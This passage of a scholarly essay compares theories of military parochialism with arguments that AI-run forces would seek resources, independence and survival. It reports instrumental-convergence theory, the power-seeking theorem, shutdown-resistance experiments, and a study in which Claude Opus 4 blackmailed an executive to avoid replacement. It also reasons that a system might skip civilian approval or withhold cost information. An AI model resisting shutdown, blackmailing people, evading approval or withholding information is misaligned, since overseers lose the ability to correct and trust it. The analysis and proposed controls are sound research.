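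Miller's study of the twentieth-century US Army supports this balance-of-power theory less than *The Sources of Military Doctrine* does. He follows the Army's main field manual, which was revised at least a dozen times, and finds that foreign threats explain many of the changes through the first half of the Cold War. Later the Army increasingly used doctrine to protect itself from unpredictable civilian policy, even though the Soviet Union was still a serious threat. This counts against the idea that danger keeps parochialism in check. Miller attributes the shift to the Army having acquired more kinds of task than it could absorb.

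### Why the French army chose defence

The French army of the 1920s and 1930s chose to rely on fortifications and prepared defences. If the simple version of the interest theory is right, it should have wanted an offensive doctrine, since it was large and proud and the political left distrusted it.

In *Imagining War*, Kier (2017, first published in 1997) explains the French army's defensive doctrine by its culture, meaning what its officers took for granted about their work. Politicians set the terms of conscription with domestic politics in mind. The left wanted short-service conscripts because it feared that professionals might act against it, while the right wanted professionals as a protection against the left. In 1928 France cut compulsory service to one year. French officers were convinced that men with so little training could hold a position but not carry out an attack, so they planned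 to defend. Kier argues that the law didn't require this, because officers with different beliefs about conscripts could have planned to attack under the same law.

Her more general objection to the interest theory is that a defensive doctrine can also bring an army money, prestige and institutional independence. A line of concrete forts is expensive, and civilians may find it as hard to understand as the railway timetable for an offensive. If either doctrine can serve the army's interests, we can't predict from those interests which one it will choose.

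French doctrine still included attack. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* points out that the army planned to weaken an attacker with defensive fire and then destroy him with a massive blow. The French called their method "methodical battle", and it moved slowly enough for commanders to rely on field telephones and couriers. Between 1923 and 1939 the army spent only 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment. The method left as little as possible to improvisation. The French case suggests that the desire for predictability, which is supposed to draw armies towards attack, can also lead them to a carefully managed defence.

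The history before 1914 raises a difficulty for Kier. French officers held much the same belief about conscripts after the Dreyfus affair, yet it led many of them to demand an offensive doctrine and longer service. A generation later the army accepted one-year service and planned to defend, so the belief alone can't explain the difference. The army had lost well over a million men in between, many of them in failed attacks, and perhaps those losses explain the change.

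Posen explains France's choice of a defensive doctrine by the balance of power. France was weaker than a fully rearmed Germany and needed British help to win a long war. A defensive doctrine would protect French industry, give Britain time to arrive and leave more of the burden to France's allies. He adds that French civilians interfered little in the details of doctrine, and that organization theory predicts an army left to itself will be slow to change its methods.

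But Sagan uses the same case to argue that France needed an army that could attack. France had allies in Eastern Europe, and its defensive doctrine left it badly placed to help them against Germany in 1938 and 1939. Posen and Sagan both explain doctrine by strategy, but they disagree about what France's strategy required. This makes the structural view less useful for prediction, because an analyst who already knows which doctrine a state chose can usually find something in its situation that would have justified it.

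Whether French doctrine caused the defeat of 1940 is a separate dispute. Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, argues against Kier that France and Britain had adequate doctrines but carried them out badly.

### Submarines, bombing and gas

Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* applies the cultural argument to escalation. Before the war, governments regarded three kinds of warfare as especially inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of civilian targets, and poison gas. According to *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro's book on the subject, the states involved wanted to observe limits on all three at the start. The limits on submarines broke down soon after the fighting began, and those on bombing lasted about a year. Britain and Germany never used gas against each other on the battlefield.

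Legro argues that restraint broke down where it conflicted with the kind of war a service already expected to fight. Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II*, a set of student notes, describes how a service can treat a wartime accident as a mistake or as permission to escalate. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London, apparently in error, and the RAF, which had spent twenty years preparing for that kind of war, bombed Berlin the next night. No major army had built its plans around gas, so officers had less reason to look for an excuse to use it.

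Culture and interest are hard to separate in these cases, since the RAF's belief in bombing also served the RAF's interests. The gas case doesn't help much, because no powerful service depended on gas for its budget or identity. The French army is a better test, because its beliefs about conscripts led it to a doctrine that a simple theory of institutional interest would not predict.

### Are soldiers readier to use force?

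Political scientists have also tried to measure whether soldiers are more willing than civilians to use force. Their results bear on the old claim that militaries like war.

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crisis*, Betts (1991) compared the advice American soldiers and civilians gave in twenty decisions about whether to intervene abroad and ten about whether to escalate. The crises included Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Van Evera cites the book to support his view that American officers have been no more hawkish than civilians since the Second World War, and he thinks their advice has become relatively more cautious since 1972. Thirty decisions by one government is a small sample, but it shows what people actually recommended.

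Intervention and escalation may need to be considered separately. Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver studied American involvement in international disputes from 1816 to 1992 and counted the military veterans in the executive branch and the legislature. According to PoliSciData's summary of their 2002 article, the United States started fewer military conflicts when more veterans were in office, but escalated further once a conflict had begun.

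Evidence from outside the United States looks less reassuring. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004), described as the first quantitative test of the belief that officers are more cautious, found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts. Its abstract suggests that officers may be cautious because civilians can punish them for a botched operation, which could reconcile this finding with the American record. If so, the behavior of Betts's generals under strong civilian control is little evidence of what soldiers would do without it.

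Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, offers a structural explanation. Countries with threatening neighbours have more occasions to fight. They also build large armies, which are better able to seize power. A military regime could therefore start more conflicts than other regimes without being any more aggressive.

Kim shows that juntas, in which a group of officers rules together, were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals. He also compares pairs of states from 1946 to 2000 and finds that juntas started more disputes involving the threat or use of force than civilian one-party regimes did, but that the difference disappears once he takes territorial rivalries into account. Civilian dictators who ruled personally were the most belligerent group, and monarchies were the most peaceful. However, juntas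 may help to keep territorial rivalries alive. If they do, taking rivalry into account would hide some of their effect.

*The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* by Mukhametov reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler method, sorting the 38 wars between states from 1946 to 2007 by the kind of government that started them. Under one classification, civilian dictatorships started 36 per cent of the wars and military dictatorships 26 per cent. Under another, party-based regimes started 29 per cent, personal dictatorships 18 per cent and military regimes 16 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about aggressiveness because they don't allow for how many governments of each kind existed or how long they lasted. A rare type of regime could be very warlike and still start only a few wars.

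Two other studies suggest that "soldiers" is too broad a category. Horowitz and Stam studied more than 2,500 leaders from 1875 to 2004 in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*. Kim reports their main finding that leaders who had served in the military but never seen combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts. In *Generals in the Cabinet*, White (2021) counted the officers in national cabinets and state councils and compared three explanations: that officers push governments towards war, that they restrain them, and that trouble comes from soldiers and civilians sharing power and making poor decisions together. White found the most support for the third.

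This research gives little support to the idea that soldiers simply like war. It provides much less evidence about doctrine, because counting who started conflicts doesn't show which war plans the army preferred or why.

### Predictions for an AI-run force

The three theories lead to different expectations about an AI-run force. The expectations in the table are inferred from research on human militaries.

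| Theory | Expected doctrine | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional interest | The system drifts towards offence if it gains from resources and freedom of action, and attack provides more of them. | Its advice changes when the benefits to the system change, even though the military situation stays the same. |
| Strategy | The system recommends the doctrine that the situation rewards. | Its advice changes with geography, allies and enemy strength, and stays the same when only the benefits to the system change. |
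| Culture | The system recommends whatever its training text and the service that designed it take for granted. | Systems with different training or designers give different advice about the same situation, and keep doing so when the benefits change. |

Researchers could test whether an AI system has interests of its own by asking it twice to plan a small country's defence against a larger neighbour. In the first version, the offensive plan would give the system more computing power and require fewer human approvals, while in the second the defensive plan would do so. A system with interests of its own should switch from attack to defence. If it recommends attack both times, it may have learned the habit from military writing, or attack may be the better plan. The researchers could then change the map, perhaps by adding a mountain range along the border, and see whether the advice changes.

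The reversal matters because, with only the first version, a system that was just repeating what it had read would look self-serving. Kier's objection also applies here, because a system seeking resources and independence may prefer defence if a defensive plan can provide them too.

A service's culture would be harder to separate from its interests. An air force might train a system on its own manuals, and the system might then recommend bombing because the manuals assume that bombing works. The air force would also benefit from that advice. Comparing the system with an army's would show that the two disagree, but not why. It would be more useful to give the air force's system a case in which bombing would work badly and the money for it would go to another service. If the system still recommended bombing, culture would be the better explanation.

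## The view that AI-run forces would acquire the same drives

The argument that machines would seek money, independence and survival is older than today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers take care to prevent it. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It would play better with more computing power, so it also has a reason to take some, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses out.

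The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources among the means that would serve almost any final goal. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue a means without feeling one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

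### Matching the goals to military interests

The closest match is between a service's budget and an agent's resources. A system with a modest goal could still demand a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use spare resources to keep checking the count, because a small chance of error always remains. An AI staff told to make sure a strait is free of mines could justify another survey in the same way. Human services also ask for more than civilians think adequate, but officers have an added motive, because a bigger budget brings promotions.

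The AI counterpart of a military's drive for independence is a drive to avoid correction. If a minister is about to replace a system's goal, the system has a reason to prevent the change, because its present goal would get less attention afterwards. This argument covers only final goals, whereas generals often resent civilians who interfere with operations too. A system trying to hold a border should accept a minister's advice on how to do so better.

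A service's survival corresponds to an agent's continued operation. Bostrom observes that software can copy itself, so the loss of one machine may matter little as long as something goes on pursuing the goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system could protect itself by spreading copies over many places. In this respect an AI system is more like a regiment, which outlives its members, than like an officer. But a system that cared only about defending the country should accept a better successor with the same goal. Human services often don't, because they protect their essence, so an air force may go on defending manned flight after missiles can do the job.

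The fourth match, between seizing the initiative and reducing uncertainty, is the weakest. Posen expects armies to favour attack because they can plan its opening moves, and a machine might value predictable results too. But the French army of the 1930s sought predictability in prepared defences. An agent that wants to keep its options open would also have strong reason to reject something like the Schlieffen plan, which left Germany unable to mobilize without starting a major war. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts a desire for resources and freedom much better than it predicts an offensive doctrine.

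The two sides of the comparison also rest on different kinds of evidence. Historians have documented military services demanding money and resisting ministers, and those records would still exist if every theory about them were wrong. The claim that an AI-run force would have such drives is deduced from premises about what a rational agent would do, so it has no other support if those premises are false.

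### The formal result

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to formalize the derivation mathematically. A small example shows the main idea. Suppose a system is at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, in which the system is off for good. The right path leads to a room with three exits, each to a different end state, and the system can take any of them.

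If each of the four end states gets a score drawn at random from the same distribution, with no ties, the highest score is equally likely to fall on any of them. It therefore lies on the right in three cases out of four, and in those cases the best policy is to avoid being off.

The theorem counts the ways of assigning rewards, so it doesn't need a random draw. Any four different scores can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest score is on the left in six of these and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Any set of rewards can be shuffled among the states. If the larger group of end states contains a copy of the smaller one, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger group as favour the smaller. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions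 favour seeking power.

They define power as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible reward functions. In the example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. They apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to one "game over" screen and survival leaves thousands of possible futures. For most ways of scoring the game, including many unlike the real one, the best policy avoids immediate death. They conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if physically able.

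The proof assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. Real systems see only part of their surroundings and rarely find the best policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the main conclusions to carry over.

Saying "most" also gives every shuffle equal weight, but developers choose rewards on purpose. A ministry that trained its system to value shutting down on command above all else would have picked one of the six assignments that favour the left path. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

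The count also depends on how an analyst divides outcomes into end states. Suppose the left path offered three as well: off after finishing the mission, after abandoning it, or after handing it to a successor. If the system could choose among them, both paths would offer the same number of options.

### What survives the objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that people who make the usual argument confuse what would be useful to have with what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to get it. Whether an agent should seek something depends on what it would take to get it, the risk of failure and what else the agent could be doing. A machine whose only goal is to fetch milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build up its resources first.

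Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and treats those desires as drawn at random. In any one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. He finds no general tendency for it to seek survival, resources or better technology, but he does find three weaker tendencies: to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later.

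The tendency to leave less to chance comes from averaging. An action that could lead to many outcomes gets a score near the middle, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel. An action with one sure outcome is more likely to score very well or very badly, and the agent picks whichever action scores highest. The effect may be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three options have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen. The tendency also does not clearly favour offensive doctrine, because an attack may leave much more to chance than staying behind a border.

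Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries open to it, meaning all the ways it could set the probabilities of different outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, practically every such agent will choose the first position, and will give something up or take some risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending the range this way because they help with so many goals.

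In practice, most options open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. To adapt one of his examples, suppose a war can end in victory, stalemate or defeat. One capability lets a system rule out any one ending, leaving the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one ending to 60 per cent, leaving the others at 20 per cent each. A system whose only goal is to avoid defeat will choose the first capability, because it can make defeat impossible. A system whose only goal is victory will choose the second, because it offers a 60 per cent chance of victory rather than 50. So even if both systems sought power, they would seek different kinds of power.

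Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is useful for almost any goal, than when it has many strong rivals, which make seeking power risky. An armed force mostly faces strong rivals, including foreign enemies, competing services and a finance ministry. A system that runs a single military network may be closer to having near-absolute power, at least within that network.

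Even the tendency to resist correction, which Gallow accepts, is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that a rational agent has no obligation to preserve its goals. Before the change, the agent is still taking the means to its goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue it. This argument may well show that giving up a goal is not irrational, but it is less reassuring about an agent that predicts what will happen after a change and picks whichever action best serves its present goal.

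Other critics doubt that an agent would give up everything else for power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor. These are good replies to the claim that AI would wipe out humanity, the subject of much of this literature. But parochialism requires a far weaker drive for power. A general can pad his budget without being willing to ruin his country for it, and a machine with an equally mild bias could still distort a war plan.

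### Do trained models behave like maximizers?

All the formal arguments assume an agent that chooses whatever best serves a consistent set of preferences. Training doesn't guarantee such an agent, and may leave a language model with habits that fit no single goal. A model could draft excellent supply plans and have no preference about whether it is run again.

Omohundro replies that competitors will exploit an agent's inconsistencies until it removes them or runs out of money. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will pay to travel in circles. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this kind. Bostrom concedes that an agent has little to lose from some inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to take advantage of them. That is an unusually unsafe assumption for armed forces, because their enemies look for weaknesses. But a force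 could repair the flaws an enemy can exploit and still be far from having one consistent goal.

Experiments on existing models give some support to both sides. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported tests in which models solving simple maths problems learned partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade reported interference rates of up to 97 per cent in some cases.

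Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda disputed this interpretation in their paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They found that the models they tested stopped resisting once the instructions gave shutdown priority. The Palisade paper nevertheless reports that several models interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

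Ambiguous instructions explain many of these runs better than a wish to survive does, but that doesn't refute instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't value its own life either, and resists shutdown only because it has games left to play. In practice, it matters whether a clear order is enough to stop a system in the middle of a task. Military orders conflict often enough that ministers should worry even if ambiguity is the right explanation.

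Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The models handled email for fictional companies, and in one scenario a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and found damaging information about him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work. In a further test, the model blackmailed him much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

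In a 2025 risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe. The company has an obvious interest in such a finding. The rating also applies to the model as people were using it at the time, so a model that planned military operations would need a new assessment.

### Selection without a goal

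These drives could also appear in a force whose systems have no goals. Omohundro mentions natural selection as a pressure that makes animals behave more rationally, and a similar process could make a military more acquisitive. The process would require systems that differ from one another, a practice of copying the ones that do well, and some link between doing well and gaining resources.

Suppose a force begins with 50 AI planning systems that tend to recommend larger roles for AI planning and 50 that don't. Commanders give the first kind more work, and at each budget round its numbers grow by 10 per cent relative to the second kind's. The first kind makes up about 72 per cent of the total after ten rounds and about 87 per cent after twenty. An outside observer would see a force whose advice increasingly favoured its own growth, even though no system had tried to expand or changed its behaviour.

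If a headquarters reports impressive results from its AI staff, others may copy its software, its instructions and its way of measuring success. Human organizations already work partly like this, since officers who win money for their service tend to get promoted and train their successors. Software makes the copying faster and more exact, which also makes it easier to copy a bias that nobody has noticed.

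Whether selection favours acquisitive systems depends on what buyers reward. Buyers would select for accuracy if they renewed the systems that gave the most accurate advice, or for obedience if they renewed those that shut down promptly. An acquisitive system does best when officials can't easily measure the quality of its advice and judge it by its size or popularity instead. The agents that US personnel have built on GenAI.mil already provide plenty of variety for selection to act on, but it is unknown whether the ones that spread are the ones that request more resources. The case for selection in AI-run forces remains an inference.

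Most of the philosophical objections don't apply to this route, because it doesn't depend on whether the systems maximize anything. For the same reason, finding no desire for power in one system would not rule this route out. An inspector would need to compare the systems a force kept with the ones it dropped.

### What civilians would have to limit

If this view is right, ministers need to control how an AI-run force grows as well as what it does. Most proposals concentrate on its actions. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) want humans at every level to be able to redirect or stop a system's actions, with built-in cutoffs and a permanent record of its decisions. They accept that this will make the system somewhat slower. A force could follow all these rules and still acquire more computing power, more tasks and more copies of its software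 each year, with a human approving every request.

Under a limit on resources, civilians would set a system's computing power, data access and weapons in advance, and the system would not help draft requests for more. Keeping it out of those requests may be hard, since an AI-run staff is likely to write the force's budget requests. Ministers would need at least one estimate of what the force needs from people or systems with nothing to gain from the result.

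An expiry date could limit a system's persistence. The system would stop unless a civilian authority decided to renew it. Armed forces will have a serious objection, because an enemy would want to switch off a country's defences. Engineers therefore have good reason to build systems that survive attacks, keep backups and reject false orders to shut down, but those features also make a system harder for its own government to stop. The government would have to keep a means of shutdown that only it can use, and test it on working systems, including in the middle of an operation.

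Self-directed expansion is anything a system does to enlarge its own role, such as copying itself, creating further agents or taking over another unit's work. Civilians could require separate approval for each of these actions. They would also need to watch what commanders copy from one another, since such imitation could enlarge a system's role without any action by the system.

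## The view that parochialism needs human careers and would end without them

A sceptic can answer the argument about what rational machines would want by asking how much parochialism would remain if nobody in the force had a job to lose. In his chapter on militarism, Van Evera gives four reasons why militaries fight harder than most agencies for money and independence: officers have only one possible employer, they compete fiercely for promotion, demands to innovate threaten their positions, and the military has enemies at home. Most of these reasons depend on officers' careers, which machines don't have.

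### Careers and the urge to grow

Van Evera distinguishes a profession, whose members can sell their skills to many buyers, from an establishment, whose members have only one buyer. A government lawyer whose department shrinks can join a private firm, but hardly anyone outside the armed forces needs an artillery commander. Officers who do find similar work often join defence companies, which depend on the same budget. An officer's prospects therefore depend on how well his service does. The commercial models on GenAI.mil also write code and answer letters for civilian customers, so even if a model cared about being employed, its position would be closer to the lawyer's.

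Most military careers are also short, because there are few senior posts and most officers have to retire in mid-life. A growing service creates posts for people it would otherwise let go. Tocqueville based his claim that soldiers want war on this link between growth and promotion. Van Evera accepts the link but does not conclude from it that soldiers want war.

Enthoven and Smith explained the US military's constant requests for more money in the same way. They wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had thousands of officers working for them whose chances of promotion rose and fell with the size of their service. One senior officer told them, "I'll ask for all I think I can get." Van Evera's chapter also includes an extreme case, the Japanese admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa, who said in 1934 that even war with the United States was acceptable "if it will get us a budget".

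But Enthoven and Smith gave another reason for parochialism that doesn't depend on promotion. These officers had spent their lives among other officers and knew little about what else the country needed. A language model has read about schools and hospitals, but if its task is to plan air defence and nobody asks it about them, its advice could be just as narrow.

Demands to innovate come from outside, as weapons and adversaries change. Posen expects officers to resist new methods that devalue what they know, and those who can't easily work elsewhere have the most to lose. In May 1940, two months before the Battle of Britain, the Air Staff tried to shut down the production lines for Spitfires and Hurricanes, the fighters that won it. A model retrained on fighter defence would not lose a command. Some resistance would probably remain, because a new weapon disrupts supply, training and communications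 whoever runs them, but without officers, most of the resistance that comes from protecting expertise and careers would disappear.

People at home oppose the military for reasons that have little to do with careers. Van Evera lists pacifists, taxpayers and people who might be drafted as opponents, and adds that liberal societies dislike the hierarchy and violence that armies require. He thinks militaries enter politics largely to defend themselves against this hostility. An AI-run force might need fewer conscripts, but it would still cost money, and some people would oppose it because machines ran it.

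But domestic opponents give a force a reason to defend itself only if someone in it cares what happens to it. Much of officers' concern comes from their careers. A machine's concern would need another source, perhaps instrumental convergence. A defender of the careers view can therefore argue that domestic opponents strengthen an existing motive, and that without officers there would be little to strengthen.

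Careers also affect what officers say. In the 1960s many US Air Force officers knew that the RS-70, a proposed reconnaissance and strike aircraft, had large flaws. According to Enthoven and Smith, they kept quiet because contradicting their chief of staff would have ended their careers, and Congress almost forced the administration to build the plane. An AI staff with no career to protect could have listed the flaws for anyone who asked. If the view is right, this candor would probably be the most useful benefit, since ministers depend on the military for most of what they know about it. The example doesn't fit the theory perfectly, because Air Force pilots could have flown for an airline and so had a better alternative than most officers.

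### Where officers' attitudes come from

Officers might bring their attitudes with them, learn them in training, or adopt them because the military rewards those who hold them. In an AI-run force, attitudes that depend on rewards should disappear because there would be nobody to promote, but a model could still pick up the attitudes that officers learn from manuals and teachers if it were trained on the same material.

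The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Van Evera cites, suggested that people inclined to use force choose military careers, and that training and promotion then favour martial virtues. *Officers and Civilians* (Garnett 2025), a study of Canada, says earlier researchers also attributed the gap between military and civilian attitudes to self-selection and socialization. Socialization is hard to separate from career incentives. The US Army, for example, teaches restraint both in the classroom and through rewards and punishments (Inkstick, *How to Train Your Dragon, Part I*). Cadets may not take the lesson seriously if their teachers won promotion without practising it.

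Some attitudes predate military service. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 battalions of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become Army officers. The cadets had to weigh the protection of civilians against military advantage and the safety of their own troops. Those who leaned Democratic generally gave civilians more weight than those who leaned Republican, and part of this gap remained after training. Because the study compares cadets with one another, it can't explain how soldiers come to differ from civilians.

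Research on policing examines selection more closely. Reny, Roman and colleagues (2025) found in *Late adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers* that students who planned to join the police already held more right-leaning views than their peers, before any police force had trained or promoted them.

Other evidence points to the institution. Hanson and Knuppe, in *Polarization versus professionalism*, ran parallel survey experiments with the American public and mid-career officers about using the military at home. The officers took their organization's norms seriously even where the public disagreed, and those who had served longest held these views most strongly. Veterans and military families did not share them. The simplest explanation is that long service teaches or rewards the norms. But officers who dislike the norms may also leave earlier, which would produce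 the same pattern even if no one's views changed.

Pride could also contribute to parochialism. In *Twice the Citizen*, Brooks used surveys of 2,901 officers, 275 veterans and 770 West Point cadets to study the belief that the military is superior to civilian society. This belief was associated with attitudes that undermine civilian control in all three groups, including cadets who had barely begun their careers and veterans who had finished theirs. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021), a survey of more than 1,200 officers and cadets, also found a growing sense of isolation and exceptionalism, although officers in the minority by race, gender or politics sometimes held quite different views.

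If pride can lead an officer to oppose a minister, the view has to be broadened to say that parochialism depends on having a human stake in the institution, and a career is only one such stake. A model has made no sacrifices to be proud of, but it might still repeat what proud officers have written, and ending careers would not prevent that. None of these surveys measured whether officers prefer war plans that enlarge their own service, so they are only indirect evidence about parochialism.

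### A bureau without salaries

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen, who had worked in the Pentagon, gave the best-known account of why agencies grow too large. In his model, a sponsor, such as a legislature, pays for a bureau's work. The head of the bureau wants a bigger budget because salary, power and reputation tend to rise with it. Only the bureau knows its costs, so it can offer a single package that the sponsor must take or leave.

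Suppose the bureau is an air force offering Q squadrons. The sponsor values them at 10Q − Q², so each extra squadron is worth less than the one before. Each squadron costs 6, for a total of 6Q.

| Squadrons | Value to the sponsor | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The efficient number of squadrons is two, where value exceeds cost by the most. The value of a little more output is 10 − 2Q, which equals the cost of 6 when Q is 2. But the air force offers four squadrons for 24. The sponsor accepts because the package is worth what it costs, though it leaves the sponsor no better off than having no air force. The air force would like a fifth squadron, but five cost 30 and the sponsor will pay at most 25 for them.

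If an AI system with no salary replaced the air force's leaders and was told to field as many squadrons as it could pay for, it would also stop at four. It would do the same if told to maximize the chance of winning, provided that each extra squadron raised that chance even slightly. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has observed it in an AI-run force. In the model, the excess comes from an objective that rises with resources, which a career gives a person and a badly chosen instruction can give a machine. Niskanen's list of what bureau heads may want includes the bureau's output as well as their pay.

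Removing the career could make the excess worse. Niskanen later accepted that officials care more about their discretionary budget, the money left over after costs, than their total budget. With the numbers above, that surplus is largest at two squadrons, which cost 12 and for which the sponsor would pay 16. Self-interested officers would therefore supply the right number of squadrons at an inflated price. The AI system with nothing to gain would supply twice as many as the country needed.

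The sponsor in Niskanen's model is much weaker than real legislatures, which bargain and hire analysts. If the sponsor knew that a squadron cost 6, it could offer 12 for two and refuse anything larger. An honest AI staff could help a great deal by revealing what smaller forces would cost, but a system told only to maximize squadrons would have a reason to withhold that information.

### Counting the cost

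Defenders of the careers view can make a good reply to the AI version of Niskanen's bureau: its designers gave it the wrong objective. If they tell it to maximize value minus cost, it stops at two squadrons. Ministers can't change a general's incentives this way, because he would still be better off in a larger service whatever they told him to want.

The answer works only as well as the designers' estimates of cost and value. Suppose a squadron's cost of 6 includes 2 for the harm done when a neighbouring country becomes alarmed and arms itself, and the designers leave that harm out. The system then counts each squadron as costing 4 and requests three. Leaving out a third of the cost brings back half of the excess. Value is harder still to estimate, since nobody can look up what another squadron is worth, and governments usually get such estimates from the armed forces themselves.

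Defenders of this view can also point out that a model is easy to replace. A cavalry officer who loses his regiment may lose his livelihood, so he has a strong reason to argue that horses still matter. A model has no pension and no family to support, and ministers could retrain or replace it as soon as they had evidence that its advice was poor. But Palisade Research's shutdown experiments give reason to doubt that such a system will always be easy to replace.

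### Independence before money

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that agencies care about budgets as much as Niskanen assumed. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he argued that they often value independence more, and will turn down money that comes with rivals, critics or unwelcome tasks. For years J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, which would have brought it more agents and a larger budget, because he feared the work would corrupt his agents and damage the bureau's reputation.

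Van Evera thinks militaries pursue independence "almost obsessively", partly because it protects their budgets and the careers that depend on them. If he is right about the reason, a force without careers would need independence less. In Wilson's account, officials also want independence because it leaves their agency with fewer people to satisfy and lets it keep doing what it thinks it does best.

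An AI-run force could have a similar reason to seek independence from civilian control, even without careers. Suppose the system counts every cost correctly and requests two squadrons, but a minister takes six hours to approve their use and enemy aircraft arrive in one. The system would do better by its own measure if it could act without approval. To remove that incentive, its designers would have to make it give weight to the minister's right to overrule it, even when the minister is wrong. That is much harder to specify than the price of a squadron. The view that parochialism needs careers therefore looks stronger on budgets than on independence.

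### What ministers would have to do

On this view, ministers would have less need to restrain the machines and more need to choose their objectives well. They would have to decide what the force should maximize and which costs it must count, and prevent the command that benefits from a larger force from changing either decision. They could also routinely ask for the best plan at half the budget. A colonel who wrote an attractive cheap plan would hurt his own service, but an AI staff would have no such reason to make the plan look bad.

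Ministers would also lose a means of control. They can promote a cooperative general and dismiss a defiant one, but a model has no career to threaten. The threat of dismissal may explain some of the military caution that *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* examines. Retraining could replace punishment, and might work better, but only if civilians have the authority to order it and people who can check the result.

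The most dangerous period might be when machines have replaced many officers but not all. If automation removed half of a service's senior posts, competition for the rest would be fiercer, and the remaining officers would have even stronger reasons to defend the programmes they ran. An impartial AI staff would then report to unusually anxious commanders, who could choose which of its findings the minister saw.

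Researchers could look for evidence among human officers now. If careers cause parochialism, military doctors and lawyers, who can work elsewhere, should defend their service's budget less than infantry or submarine officers do. Officers in their last post should defend it less than those still hoping for promotion, unless they expect to join a defence company.

A test on AI models could use the air force example with three sets of instructions. One would tell the model to field as many squadrons as it could, another to maximize value minus cost, and another to play a general whose promotion depends on the size of the force. If the model chose four squadrons only when it played the general, the careers view would gain a good deal of support. If it also chose four when told to field as many as possible, careers would not be necessary for the excess, though a better objective might still remove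 it. If it chose more than two even after counting every cost, that would count against the careers view, and its training on military writing would be one possible cause to investigate. The researchers would have to put the numbers inside a realistic planning task, because a model that recognized a textbook exercise would probably just solve it.

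## The view that the interests would stay with the people and firms around the machines

On this view, automation changes who does the planning, but the people and firms around the machines keep their interests and pursue them through the machines. An AI staff with no career of its own would still work for a general who has one, run on software that a company wants to keep selling, and depend on politicians who want the programme to look successful.

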